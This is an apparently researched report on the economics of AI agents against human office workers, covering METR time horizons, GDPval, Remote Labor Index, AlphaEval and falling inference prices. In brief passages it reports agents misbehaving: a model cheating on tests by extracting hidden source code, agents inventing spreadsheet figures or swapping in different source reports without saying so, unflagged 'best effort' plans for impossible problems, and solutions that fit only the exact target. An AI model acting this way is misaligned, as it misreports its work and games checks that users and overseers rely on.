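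Redwood Research predicts in a post that an agent's cost will rise in proportion to task length at first, as it does for people, and then much more steeply as the agent nears the limit of its ability. With a better model, cost would stay proportional for longer tasks. Redwood illustrates this with invented data, and its claim that most progress in 2025 followed this pattern was an informed guess.

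A 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, published on Redwood Research's blog, estimated the cost of each run from the tokens used and the model's list prices, then divided it by what a person would cost for the same task. Among tasks that each model completed and whose length was close to its horizon, the median cost ratio for current frontier models was about 3%. The ratio did not trend upward across model generations. At 3%, the two-hour task would cost $3.60, so $3 is a realistic figure for a successful attempt at a software task.

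The author also calculated how horizons would have grown if companies had capped AI spending at a set fraction of the human cost. For each task length, the author multiplied the probability that the agent succeeds by the probability that a success stays under the limit. The affordable horizon is the longest task for which this product is at least 50%. It doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both without a limit and with limits from 1/4 down to 1/32 of the human cost. The tightest limit would allow $3.75 for our $120 task. Fewer models can work within that limit, so its doubling time is estimated from fewer data points.

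Ord's hourly cost estimates are much higher than the reanalysis's because he divided a spending limit by a horizon, and most tasks cost much less than the limit. METR fits its curve to tasks of all lengths, so a model's horizon gets longer when it completes tasks well beyond that horizon, and the budget has to be large enough to pay for those long tasks. For GPT-5, Ord's method in effect divided the cost of completing a four-hour task by a 1.6-hour horizon. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, but Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Across the models in the reanalysis, the method overstated the median hourly cost of successful tasks by a factor of 9 to 64.

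The reanalysis is convincing on this point. A company that allows an agent to spend up to $10 on a task doesn't spend $10 every time. Ord's figures are closer to the cost of getting the last bit of ability out of a model, which matters mainly to a company that wants its agents to attempt the hardest tasks they can sometimes do.

The 3% figure covers only successful runs, but a company also pays for failed ones. Agents may also succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap to run. Suppose an agent completes half of our two-hour tasks at $3.60 each, and costs $20 on each of the others before giving up. With one failure per success, each completed task costs $23.60, or about 20% of the worker's $120. That is more than six times the reported ratio, but AI is still much cheaper. Each failed attempt would have to cost about $116 for the AI to cost as much as the worker.

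When the author included failed runs, the median ratio rose for OpenAI's early reasoning models, whose failed runs were also expensive, and barely changed for most others. A few very expensive failures can still leave a median almost unchanged. The author also assumed that agents read and write equal numbers of tokens. This probably overstates their costs, because agents usually read far more than they write, and reading is cheaper per token. For the DeepSeek example at the start of this report, the assumption would give a cost of $4.62 instead of just under $3.

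These uncertainties could make the true figure several times higher than 3%, but still far below 100%. A bigger omission is the cost of having a person check the work, which neither Ord nor the reanalysis had to include because METR's tasks are scored automatically.

### Cost per success on longer tasks

A cost ratio that holds near a model's horizon may not hold for much longer tasks, where most attempts fail. The half-life model gives a rough idea of what happens there. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by one time horizon:

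probability of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ time horizon)

If the cost of an attempt is proportional to the length of the task, and the agent tries until it succeeds, then

cost per success = cost per hour of task × task length × 2^(task length ÷ time horizon)

A person's pay rises in proportion to the length of the task, but the agent's cost per success rises exponentially. The agent in our example costs $3 for a two-hour task and succeeds 70% of the time, which implies a horizon of about 3.9 hours. The table extends the example to longer tasks, with and without review. The figures with review assume that someone reviews every attempt and that each review takes one-sixth as long as the task, like the 20-minute review in the original example.

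| Task length | Success rate | Inference cost per success | Cost per success with review | Worker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 70% | $4 | $33 | $120 |
| 4 hours | 49% | $12 | $94 | $240 |
| 8 hours | 24% | $50 | $383 | $480 |
| 16 hours | 6% | $416 | $3,190 | $960 |
| 24 hours | 1.4% | $2,600 | $19,900 | $1,440 |

If inference is the only cost counted, the agent is cheaper than the worker on tasks of up to about 21 hours. Adding the cost of human review lowers that limit to 9.3 hours. Making inference ten times cheaper would raise the first limit to 34 hours but the second to only 10.0 hours. Doubling the agent's time horizon would double both limits. A longer horizon would therefore do far more than a lower price to make agents worth using on long tasks that people have to check.

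The cost model is too simple to give reliable estimates. Like the cost-of-pass formula, it assumes that every retry has the same chance of success. But METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Tasks don't get steadily harder for AI as they get longer. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 models and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an agent's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Under the half-life model, by contrast, an agent with a ten-minute horizon would complete 87% of two-minute tasks and only 12.5% of half-hour tasks.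 The model is more useful for comparing the effects of price and reliability than for predicting a particular bill.

### Cheaper than a person, or not at all

In *Expenditure on Agents* (April 2026), METR researcher Tom Cunningham goes further than the reanalysis. He argues that agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all.

If he is right, the cost threshold is a poor predictor of when AI will take over a task. An agent would usually cost less than a person from the day it could do the work, so companies would not have to wait for the price to fall. Replacement could start as soon as agents were able to do the task, and any delay after that would have other causes.

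Cunningham also argues that companies may spend little on agents even when agents are very valuable to them. A company that wants the largest gain keeps spending until another dollar brings in only one more dollar of value. At that point,

spending ÷ value = elasticity

where the elasticity is the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. Suppose agents produce $1,000 of value, and 1% more spending would raise that by only 0.1%. The company should then be spending $100. If returns on agents diminish faster than returns on people, agents' share of the budget will be smaller than their share of the value. An increase in AI spending would be a poor measure of how much work agents had taken over.

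Cunningham's essay is mainly an argument and has little data of its own, but other evidence fits it. His claim would predict both the 3% cost ratio and GPT-5's tendency to always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others. In a review of ways to measure AI ability, METR also quotes McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models improved mainly because they could do more tasks and do them more reliably, and less because they were more efficient.

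The claim is weaker for work that is easy to check, where an agent can keep trying. For some of these tasks, Redwood Research expects that eight times as much computing might double the length of task an agent can do. Each doubling in length would multiply the agent's cost relative to a person's by four. Starting from 3% of a person's cost, the agent would be cheaper on tasks up to nearly six times as long. Beyond that length, it could still do some of the work but would cost more than a person, a case Cunningham considers rare. He considers the claim that agents can't do some tasks at any price harder to test than the claim that their returns diminish faster than people's, and he puts more weight on the second.

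### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that directly compares agents with people at the same cost. It is the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent does better than people below that budget and worse above it. The measure suits problems where more work keeps producing better results, such as making a program run faster.

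METR estimated the cost of human work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight high-end chips. Since May 2024, contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors, who estimated that six of their contributions had taken about 140 hours and produced a combined improvement of 9.8%. It also had a language model estimate the effort behind every contribution, and corrected the results using the interviews. From this evidence, METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

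Six models then worked on the problem without human help, each with up to $10,000 for tokens and chip time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that held up when METR re-ran their solutions, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons from $600 to about $3,300. The two best were Claude Opus 4.8, which cut training time by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5, which cut it by about 1%.

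At $2,500 for each 1%, the improvement from Opus 4.8 would have cost about $3,750 in human labour. A company that let the agent spend $10,000 would have paid well over twice that. If it had stopped the agent well before spending reached $3,300, it would probably have got more improvement per dollar than from people. The same agent can be cheaper or more expensive than people on the same problem, depending on how much improvement the company wants. The cost threshold doesn't account for this because it is based on a single price for each task.

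Running the agents twice wouldn't necessarily double the gain. METR compares finding improvements to picking apples, where an agent quickly picks the ones it can reach and then runs out, while people can reach others. The agents mostly adjusted settings, and GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution.

In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on chip time for experiments to test the agents' ideas, and the rest went on inference. At a total cost of $3,300, inference would account for only $330 to $990, so comparing inference cost with pay would leave out most of the expense. The human contributors spent much less on chips. The two whom METR interviewed had each paid about $3,000 to $4,000 across a combined 25 record-setting contributions. METR thinks its set-up encouraged the agents to run wasteful experiments, but doubts that cheaper experiments would change the expenditure horizons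 dramatically, because the agents' progress slowed so early.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% improvement cost people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120. If it cost them $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. Some of the agents' work was also of little use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best models, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and half of that from GPT-5.5. The other ideas included tricks that worked only because they fitted the exact target.

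NanoGPT is also a single, unusually convenient problem, with a clear score and steady past progress. The models' developers may have trained them on it. Other AI systems had already contributed improvements before the agents started, leaving fewer for the agents to find.

The expenditure horizon compares agents working alone with people working alone, but companies often combine the two. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540, so Fable 5 would be the better choice even if it cost several hundred dollars more to run. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it doesn't measure how much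 either model helps compared with using none.

### Newer models and messier work

The newest models are harder to measure, so their cost ratios are also less certain. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same set-up. In one case the agent extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. A solution that exploits a flaw in the test still uses tokens, and a company would have to pay for careful checking to find out that it was worthless.

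The human completion times in the comparison are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves varied much more. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction and turn a cost ratio of 3% into anything from 1.3% to 7%. METR (2026) estimated that, for recent models, other reasonable choices of curve could cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and as much as double the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon would matter more to an office that needs dependable work.

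Agents do worse when success is hard to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The cost of an attempt matters little on such tasks because the agents don't produce acceptable work at any price tested.

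The gap may be just as large on everyday company work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples are uncertain because he estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI ability.

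Even a much smaller gap could change whether an agent is worth using. Suppose our agent's horizon on a company's own work were one hour instead of 3.9. Under the half-life model, it would complete the two-hour task 25% of the time, and each success would cost $92 including review, still less than the worker's $120. With a half-hour horizon, each success would cost $368, about three times as much as the worker, although each attempt would still cost only $3 to run.

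## Benchmark measurements on other professional work

Outside software, a computer usually can't score the work, so a fair comparison of AI and office workers has to include how good the work is and what it costs to have a person review it.

### Cheap work with invented data

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford gave people and AI agents the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They estimate that 287 computer-based occupations in the US depend on these skills. The researchers hired 48 freelancers, three per task, who could use any software they liked, including AI. Four AI agents each attempted all 16 tasks.

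The two agents with estimated costs ran for less than a tenth of the freelancers' average price of $24.79 per task. On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88% less time. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and the cost estimates don't include checking or fixing the work. At our worker's rate of $60 an hour, the difference between the agents' costs and the freelancers' price would pay for only 22 to 24 minutes of checking per task.

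Some of the failures would also be slow to detect. One agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the bills, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. A reviewer could catch this only by comparing the spreadsheet with the bills, which is most of the original task. In another case, an agent struggled to extract numbers from company reports the user supplied, and switched to reports it found online.

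The models in the study, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well out of date, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents. The observations about dividing work between people and agents may stay relevant for longer. On one data analysis task, an agent got stuck looking for the right files. Once a person had found them, the agent finished the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

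About a quarter of the freelancers used AI themselves. Those who used it for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who worked without it, while those who gave it whole tasks were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug what it produced. The slowdown is weak evidence because it is based on only about three of the 48 freelancers.

### The cost of review in GDPval

*GDPval* gives unusually detailed figures for the cost of review. The full benchmark contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. In one, an audio technician draws a stage plan for a touring band. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour.

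On average, these 220 tasks took a professional 404 minutes, which cost $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per attempt, so without counting review, it was 474 times cheaper than the professional and 90 times faster.

The researchers then calculated the cost and time if a professional tried the model once, reviewed the result, and did the task from scratch whenever the model's version was no better than a professional's. GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons, so the professional would have to redo 61% of the tasks. The average cost per task is about $307, made up of $0.76 for inference, $86 for review and $220 for redoing failed tasks. Working without GPT-5 costs only 1.18 times as much and takes 1.12 times as long. If the professional instead keeps asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one is good enough, working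 without it costs 1.63 times as much.

The table gives the same calculation for four OpenAI models. A gain below 1 means using the model costs more than not using it.

| Model | Win rate | Inference cost per attempt | Raw cost gain | Gain with one try | Gain with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
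| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

GPT-4o has the lowest running cost of the models, at 7 cents per attempt, but it is the only one that loses money. It fails so often, and its work takes so long to review, that the company would spend 11% more than it would without the model. At these costs, a model has to win about 24% of comparisons to be worth trying. Making GPT-5 free would save 76 cents out of $307.

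Review also limits how much a better model can save. Even if a model won every comparison and cost nothing to run, the company would still pay $86 for review, so the work would be only 4.2 times cheaper. To save more, the company would have to make review faster or skip it for some outputs.

The $86 may overstate the cost of review by a company's own staff. The researchers timed people reviewing a task for the first time, whereas someone who had asked for the work would already know the files and what they wanted. Review takes 17% of the task time in our two-hour example, compared with 27% in the benchmark. At 27%, the review in our example would cost $32, and the total cost of an accepted result would rise from $59 to $71.

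The calculation also rests on the harsh assumption that a company would throw away all work that lost to an experienced professional's. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of these cases and rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If a company redid only the bad and catastrophic ones, the average cost would fall to about $151, and GPT-5 would be 2.4 times cheaper than the professional. A company's savings therefore depend a good deal on whether it needs excellent or merely adequate work.

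### Scores for newer models

The models in the table are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do much better. In later results on the same benchmark, the top model won or tied about 74% of comparisons with professionals. If a company accepts ties and has the model try each task once, the average cost would be about $180 plus inference, or about half the cost of having the professional do the task.

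The most recent rankings use a different scale. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* runs models on OpenAI's tasks and gives each an Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margin of error is about 25 points either way, so the three are effectively tied. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the reference point at 1600, and Opus 5.5's 266-point lead means it would win about 82% of comparisons between the two.

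These ratings compare models only with each other. To calculate its savings, a company would need to know how often a model's work is as good as a professional's, and it can't work that out from an Elo rating of 1866.

Other tests suggest that the newest models still often fail at longer office work. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests work across several business applications. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1%. GPT-6 Astra also scored 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks. Progress is fast, but at these success rates, reviewing and repairing the work would still cost far more than inference.

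### Freelance projects that a client would accept

Experts in the GDPval comparisons chose between two pieces of work, but a paying client only has to decide whether to accept one. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around that decision. Its 240 projects, mostly bought from freelancers as samples of past work, include product designs, animations, architectural plans and data analysis. The projects took people 28.9 hours and cost $632.60 on average, although half cost $200 or less.

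Evaluators open the agent's files alongside the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects where the agent's version passes this test and is at least as good as the professional's. In 2025 the best agent's automation rate was 2.5%, or six of 240 projects.

By July 2026 the highest success rate had risen sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 successfully completed 15.8% of the projects, or about 38, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

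Running the agents wasn't especially cheap either. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. If every Fable 5 project had reached the cap, each accepted project would have cost $949 in inference, including failures, which is more than the freelancers charged on average. Most projects finished below the cap, so the true figure is lower. If the accepted projects had average prices, Fable 5 would have to cost less than about $100 per project attempted to be cheaper than the freelancers.

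The freelancers also cost only about $22 an hour. If our $60-an-hour worker had taken the same time, each project would have cost $1,734, and a company could have spent up to $274 per attempt on the agent and still broken even. These figures assume that the company tries the agent on every project. It would save more if it could predict which projects the agent would probably complete.

Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure called autoflation, which counts a saving only when the agent's work is both acceptable and cheaper:

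autoflation = 1 − (cost of all projects using the cheapest acceptable option for each ÷ cost of all projects using freelancers)

If an agent fails on a project, its cost is treated as infinite, so the freelancer remains the cheapest option. Suppose four projects cost $100, $200, $500 and $1,200 with freelancers, for a total of $2,000. An agent spends $50 on each and completes only the two cheapest. The automation rate is 50%, but the total cost falls only to $1,800, so autoflation is 10%. If the agent had needed $120 for the $100 project, completing it would have added nothing to autoflation.

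Autoflation is a better guide than the cost ratio to what a client could save, but it still overstates the saving. In the example, the client also pays $100 for the two failed attempts, which halves the saving to $100, or 5%. Somebody must also inspect all four deliverables. The measure also assumes that the client knows in advance which option will be cheapest for each project. If the accepted projects had typical prices, autoflation with Fable 5 alone would be below 15.8%, because the agent's work isn't free.

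### Using AI to review AI

Having another AI check the work could cut review costs. The Center for AI Safety tried this with an automated judge, which it adjusted until it matched human decisions on earlier models. On newer models, the judge accepted far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help a company choose between agents, but not decide which work to send to a client.

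A bathroom redesign shows why judging this work is difficult. GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of the room and realistic pictures of it. The picture it delivered looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A reviewer has to open the 3D model in design software to notice this. Current agents are weak at using such software, so an AI judge is likely to miss the mistakes an AI worker makes.

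The Center for AI Safety found that an AI reviewer can still improve work before a person sees it. In the July tests, a second agent criticised each deliverable, and the first agent revised it until the second approved it or the budget ran out. This also makes each attempt more expensive.

METR's time horizons work for software because agents tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. On the freelance projects, agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human completion time increased. Agents finished some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would have taken people hours, but couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. In *GDPval*, however, win rates did fall as tasks got longer. A company therefore can't use a time horizon measured on software to predict which of its other tasks an agent can do.

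### Tasks from companies

AlphaEval, the benchmark that Lu and colleagues built with seven companies, is closer to everyday office work. Its 94 tasks include screening job applicants, choosing parts for a purchase order and scheduling visits for a clinical trial. The researchers kept much of the vagueness of the original requests. Claude Opus 4.6 got the best result, 64.41 out of 100, running in Anthropic's agent software, Claude Code. It scored only 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex, so the software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model.

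Results varied even more between kinds of work. The best score in procurement was 88.09, but no agent scored above 38.91 in human resources. In one hiring task, agents had to pick six internship candidates from 24 résumés, and were scored against the company's choices for interview. Some criteria were subjective, such as a passion for new technology. A low score on such a task could partly reflect arbitrary choices by the company, but a company would still have to check the work of an agent that disagreed with it so often.

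Lu and colleagues estimate that all 94 tasks would take professionals 2,420 hours and cost $154,000 to $231,000. They multiply the agents' scores by these costs and conclude that the best agent delivered labour worth $110,000 to $165,000. This probably overstates what a company would save. A half-correct clinical schedule is worth less than half the price, because one wrong starting date shifts every later visit, and someone has to find the mistake and recalculate the rest. When no solution to a purchasing problem met all the requirements, the agents usually made up a "best effort" plan without saying that the problem was impossible.

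Newer models are stronger than Opus 4.6, but they still score low on strict tests. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents 50 professional tax assignments involving 1,789 files. An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the marking criteria. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. A tax firm that redid every failed return from scratch would save money with Sonnet 5.5 only if inference and review together cost less than 10.8% of doing the return by hand. An attempt that meets 90% of the criteria fails the test, but it could still save an accountant time if the mistakes are easy to find.

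### Work with checkable answers

Agents do far better on difficult work when someone has already turned it into a precise question with a checkable answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them without help, for a total of $116.28, or $2.33 per problem. An eight-hour day at our worker's $60 an hour costs $480, so the cost ratio is about 0.5%. It would be even lower at a leading physicist's pay.

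The researchers at first thought GPT-6 Astra had got several more problems wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found that the mistakes were in the experts' own solutions. This matters for the cost of review, because reviewers can't assume that human work is correct. It may even make sense to skip the review. Suppose a two-hour check costs $120 and 2% of answers are wrong. Checking every answer would cost $6,000 for each mistake caught, so the checks would be justified only if a mistake cost more than that.

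Chandra and colleagues point out that a precise calculation comes late in research. A physicist first has to find a question worth asking, work out how to turn it into a calculation, and sometimes switch to an easier version when the original is too hard. In their experience, current agents aren't good at making that switch and are poor at judging which problems are worth working on.

Running costs also rise when agents have to do more of the research. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) asks them to review the literature, run simulations or analyses and write up the results. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $26.91 per task, more than eleven times as much as on the calculations, and one task in twenty cost over $90. Even $90 is less than the cost of two hours of our worker's time, so the running cost matters less than the quality of the research and how long a physicist needs to check it.

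Tiny online tasks that a computer marks are at the other extreme. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use in experiments, such as adding three numbers or copying distorted text. It assumed that a participant earns 25 cents for each correct answer, and had each model try every task 20 times. Every model earned more than its inference cost, with average net gains of $2.66 to $3.92 out of a possible $5. The models made many mistakes, but the only penalty for a mistake was a missed payment. When marking is automatic and errors are harmless, the cost threshold describes the incentive to use AI well.

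### What the tests leave out

Most office work doesn't start with a precise question. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "work openness" for how much an agent has to find out for itself before and during a task. Work openness is low in most benchmarks because the agent receives the instructions and all the files it needs. One experiment in *GDPval* cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

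Supplying that context takes people's time. Lu and colleagues spent about a month with each company turning its needs into tasks. One company said it wanted to convert Word documents into a structured data format, but the researchers learned in meetings that the work was a four-stage process that depended on the rules of clinical trials. Even brief preparation can cost more than running the model. If our worker spends 15 minutes explaining the two-hour task and finding the files, that adds $15, five times the cost of inference. The worker can reuse the instructions the following week, so some of this cost is one-off.

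Xu and colleagues also distinguish work that ends on delivery from work that carries on afterwards, which they call "work persistence". An accountant who files a tax return may have to answer questions about it a year later. Benchmarks usually stop when the agent hands in its work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required dealing with other people or whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Epoch AI concludes that even high scores on benchmarks like these wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole digital profession.

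A one-shot test can also make agents look worse than they are. Freelancers often revise their work after a client comments, and some of the rejected projects might have passed after a round of corrections. Chandra and colleagues expect that feedback from a physicist would substantially improve even the weakest agents they tested. But the person giving the feedback must also be paid, and none of these benchmarks measures how much of that person's time an agent would need.

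Finally, the cost calculation leaves out the damage that mistakes could do in real work. Experts who re-examined the comparisons GPT-5 lost in *GDPval* rated its work as catastrophic in about 3% of them, or up to 1.8% of all its attempts. Catastrophic meant harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. With one try per task, GPT-5 saves about $54 a task. If reviewers missed every catastrophic attempt, average damage of about $3,000 from each would cancel that saving. If they caught nine out of ten, the average damage from each one they missed would have to reach about $30,000.

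## Price records for AI and the supply of computing power

The $3 cost per attempt is based on prices from September 2026. A company redesigning a job around an agent also needs some idea of what the agent will cost in two years. The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling fast, but the cost of running the best model has been rising.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) measured how the cost of a given level of AI performance has changed since 2023, using five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill such as chess. For each benchmark, they tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score. They counted the cost of answering the questions, so a lower price per token doesn't make a model cheaper if it needs far more tokens. The cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or a factor of about 13 per year.

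Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. A reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for about four hundredths of a cent, roughly 725 times less. Prices fell faster in maths (by a factor of 16 to 19 a year) than in games (7 to 10). They also fell fastest just after AI first reached a given score, by a factor of 75 a year, and slowed to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. This may be because the first company to reach a level can charge extra until its rivals catch up.

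A 13-fold fall in price would cut the cost of an attempt in our example from $3 to 23 cents, a small saving compared with the cost of review and rework. The fall matters much more for tasks where AI is still too expensive. Suppose an agent costs $1,200 for the $120 task, ten times as much as the worker. If its price fell 13-fold a year, it would cost the same as the worker in about 11 months. If its price fell fivefold a year, that would take about 17 months. High running costs could therefore delay replacement by a year or two, but probably not by a decade.

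Other estimates of the fall are lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the cheapest available price, and found that a fixed level of performance became five to ten times cheaper per year between April 2024 and November 2025. An older estimate from Epoch AI, based on the price per token, put the fall at 9 to 900 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap partly to newer models using more tokens, which a price per token doesn't capture. Their estimate for software engineering, the closest of their benchmarks to office work, is 4.7 times a year, but it rests on 13 data points and its confidence interval includes no fall at all.

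Epoch AI also gives a reason to expect prices to fall more slowly for real work than for benchmarks. Developers often make cheap models by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere. Below some size, a model may not be able to work as a capable agent however its developer trains it.

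A company gets these savings only if it keeps switching models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. When he tracked each model's price over time, as statistical agencies do for software, prices fell by only about 10% a year. When he adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, they fell by about 52% a year. This is still far slower than Emberson and Roodman's figure, probably because they follow a buyer who always finds the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu covers the whole market. Zhu's estimate is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions models may have seen in training hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the annual estimate by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of its size.

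A company that changes models has to test the new one on its own work to see what mistakes it makes. If that takes our worker two days, it costs $960. At a saving of $2.77 per attempt, the company needs about 350 attempts to earn that back.

### The cost of using the best model

Companies often want the best model instead of last year's performance at a lower price. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold each year, even though tokens generally became cheaper. Better scores came from larger models and models that wrote out more reasoning before answering.

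The share of progress that came from higher spending varied by benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, performance improved about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the benchmark fixed. On software engineering and competition maths, the best models' performance improved only 12% to 14% faster than performance adjusted for cost. In maths, a model with a 10-cent budget could match what a model with a $1 budget had achieved about three months earlier.

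If the cost of our $3 attempt tripled every year, it would pass the worker's $120 in about three years and four months. If it grew 18-fold every year, it would take 15 months. Neither is a good forecast, because the trends come from only a handful of record-setting models per benchmark and track spending on the same questions, whereas a company would stop upgrading for a task once its current model did it well enough. The reanalysis of METR's data also found no upward trend in the cost ratio on software tasks near the limit of each model's ability.

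### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

A lower price per token can go with a higher bill. Suppose that an early AI assistant uses 50,000 tokens on the two-hour task, at $20 per million tokens, and so costs $1. Later the price falls tenfold to $2 per million, but the company switches to an agent that plans, looks things up and tests its work, and uses thirty times as many tokens:

old bill = 50,000 × $20 ÷ 1,000,000 = $1

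new bill = 1,500,000 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000 = $3

The bill triples, and the cost ratio rises from 0.8% to 2.5%, but the company may still be better off. If the assistant succeeded half the time, the agent succeeds 70% of the time, and a review still costs $20, the cost of an accepted result falls from $81 to $59.

Zhu similarly found that, across the market, the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell. Agents have also increased token use. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, compared with 1.4 trillion for people.

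Most of those tokens, however, were text that the agents had already read. Providers can cache this text, storing the results of processing it, and typically charge much less when the model rereads it. If 1.2 million of the 1.5 million tokens in our example were rereads at a tenth of the usual price, the agent would cost 84 cents instead of $3, less than the original assistant. Comparing token counts alone therefore overstates how much more agents cost. But caching uses data-centre memory, which is in short supply.

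### How many agents the chips could run

A price list shows what a company pays for a little more AI. If most employers tried to replace staff in the same year, there might not be enough chips to supply the computing power they would need.

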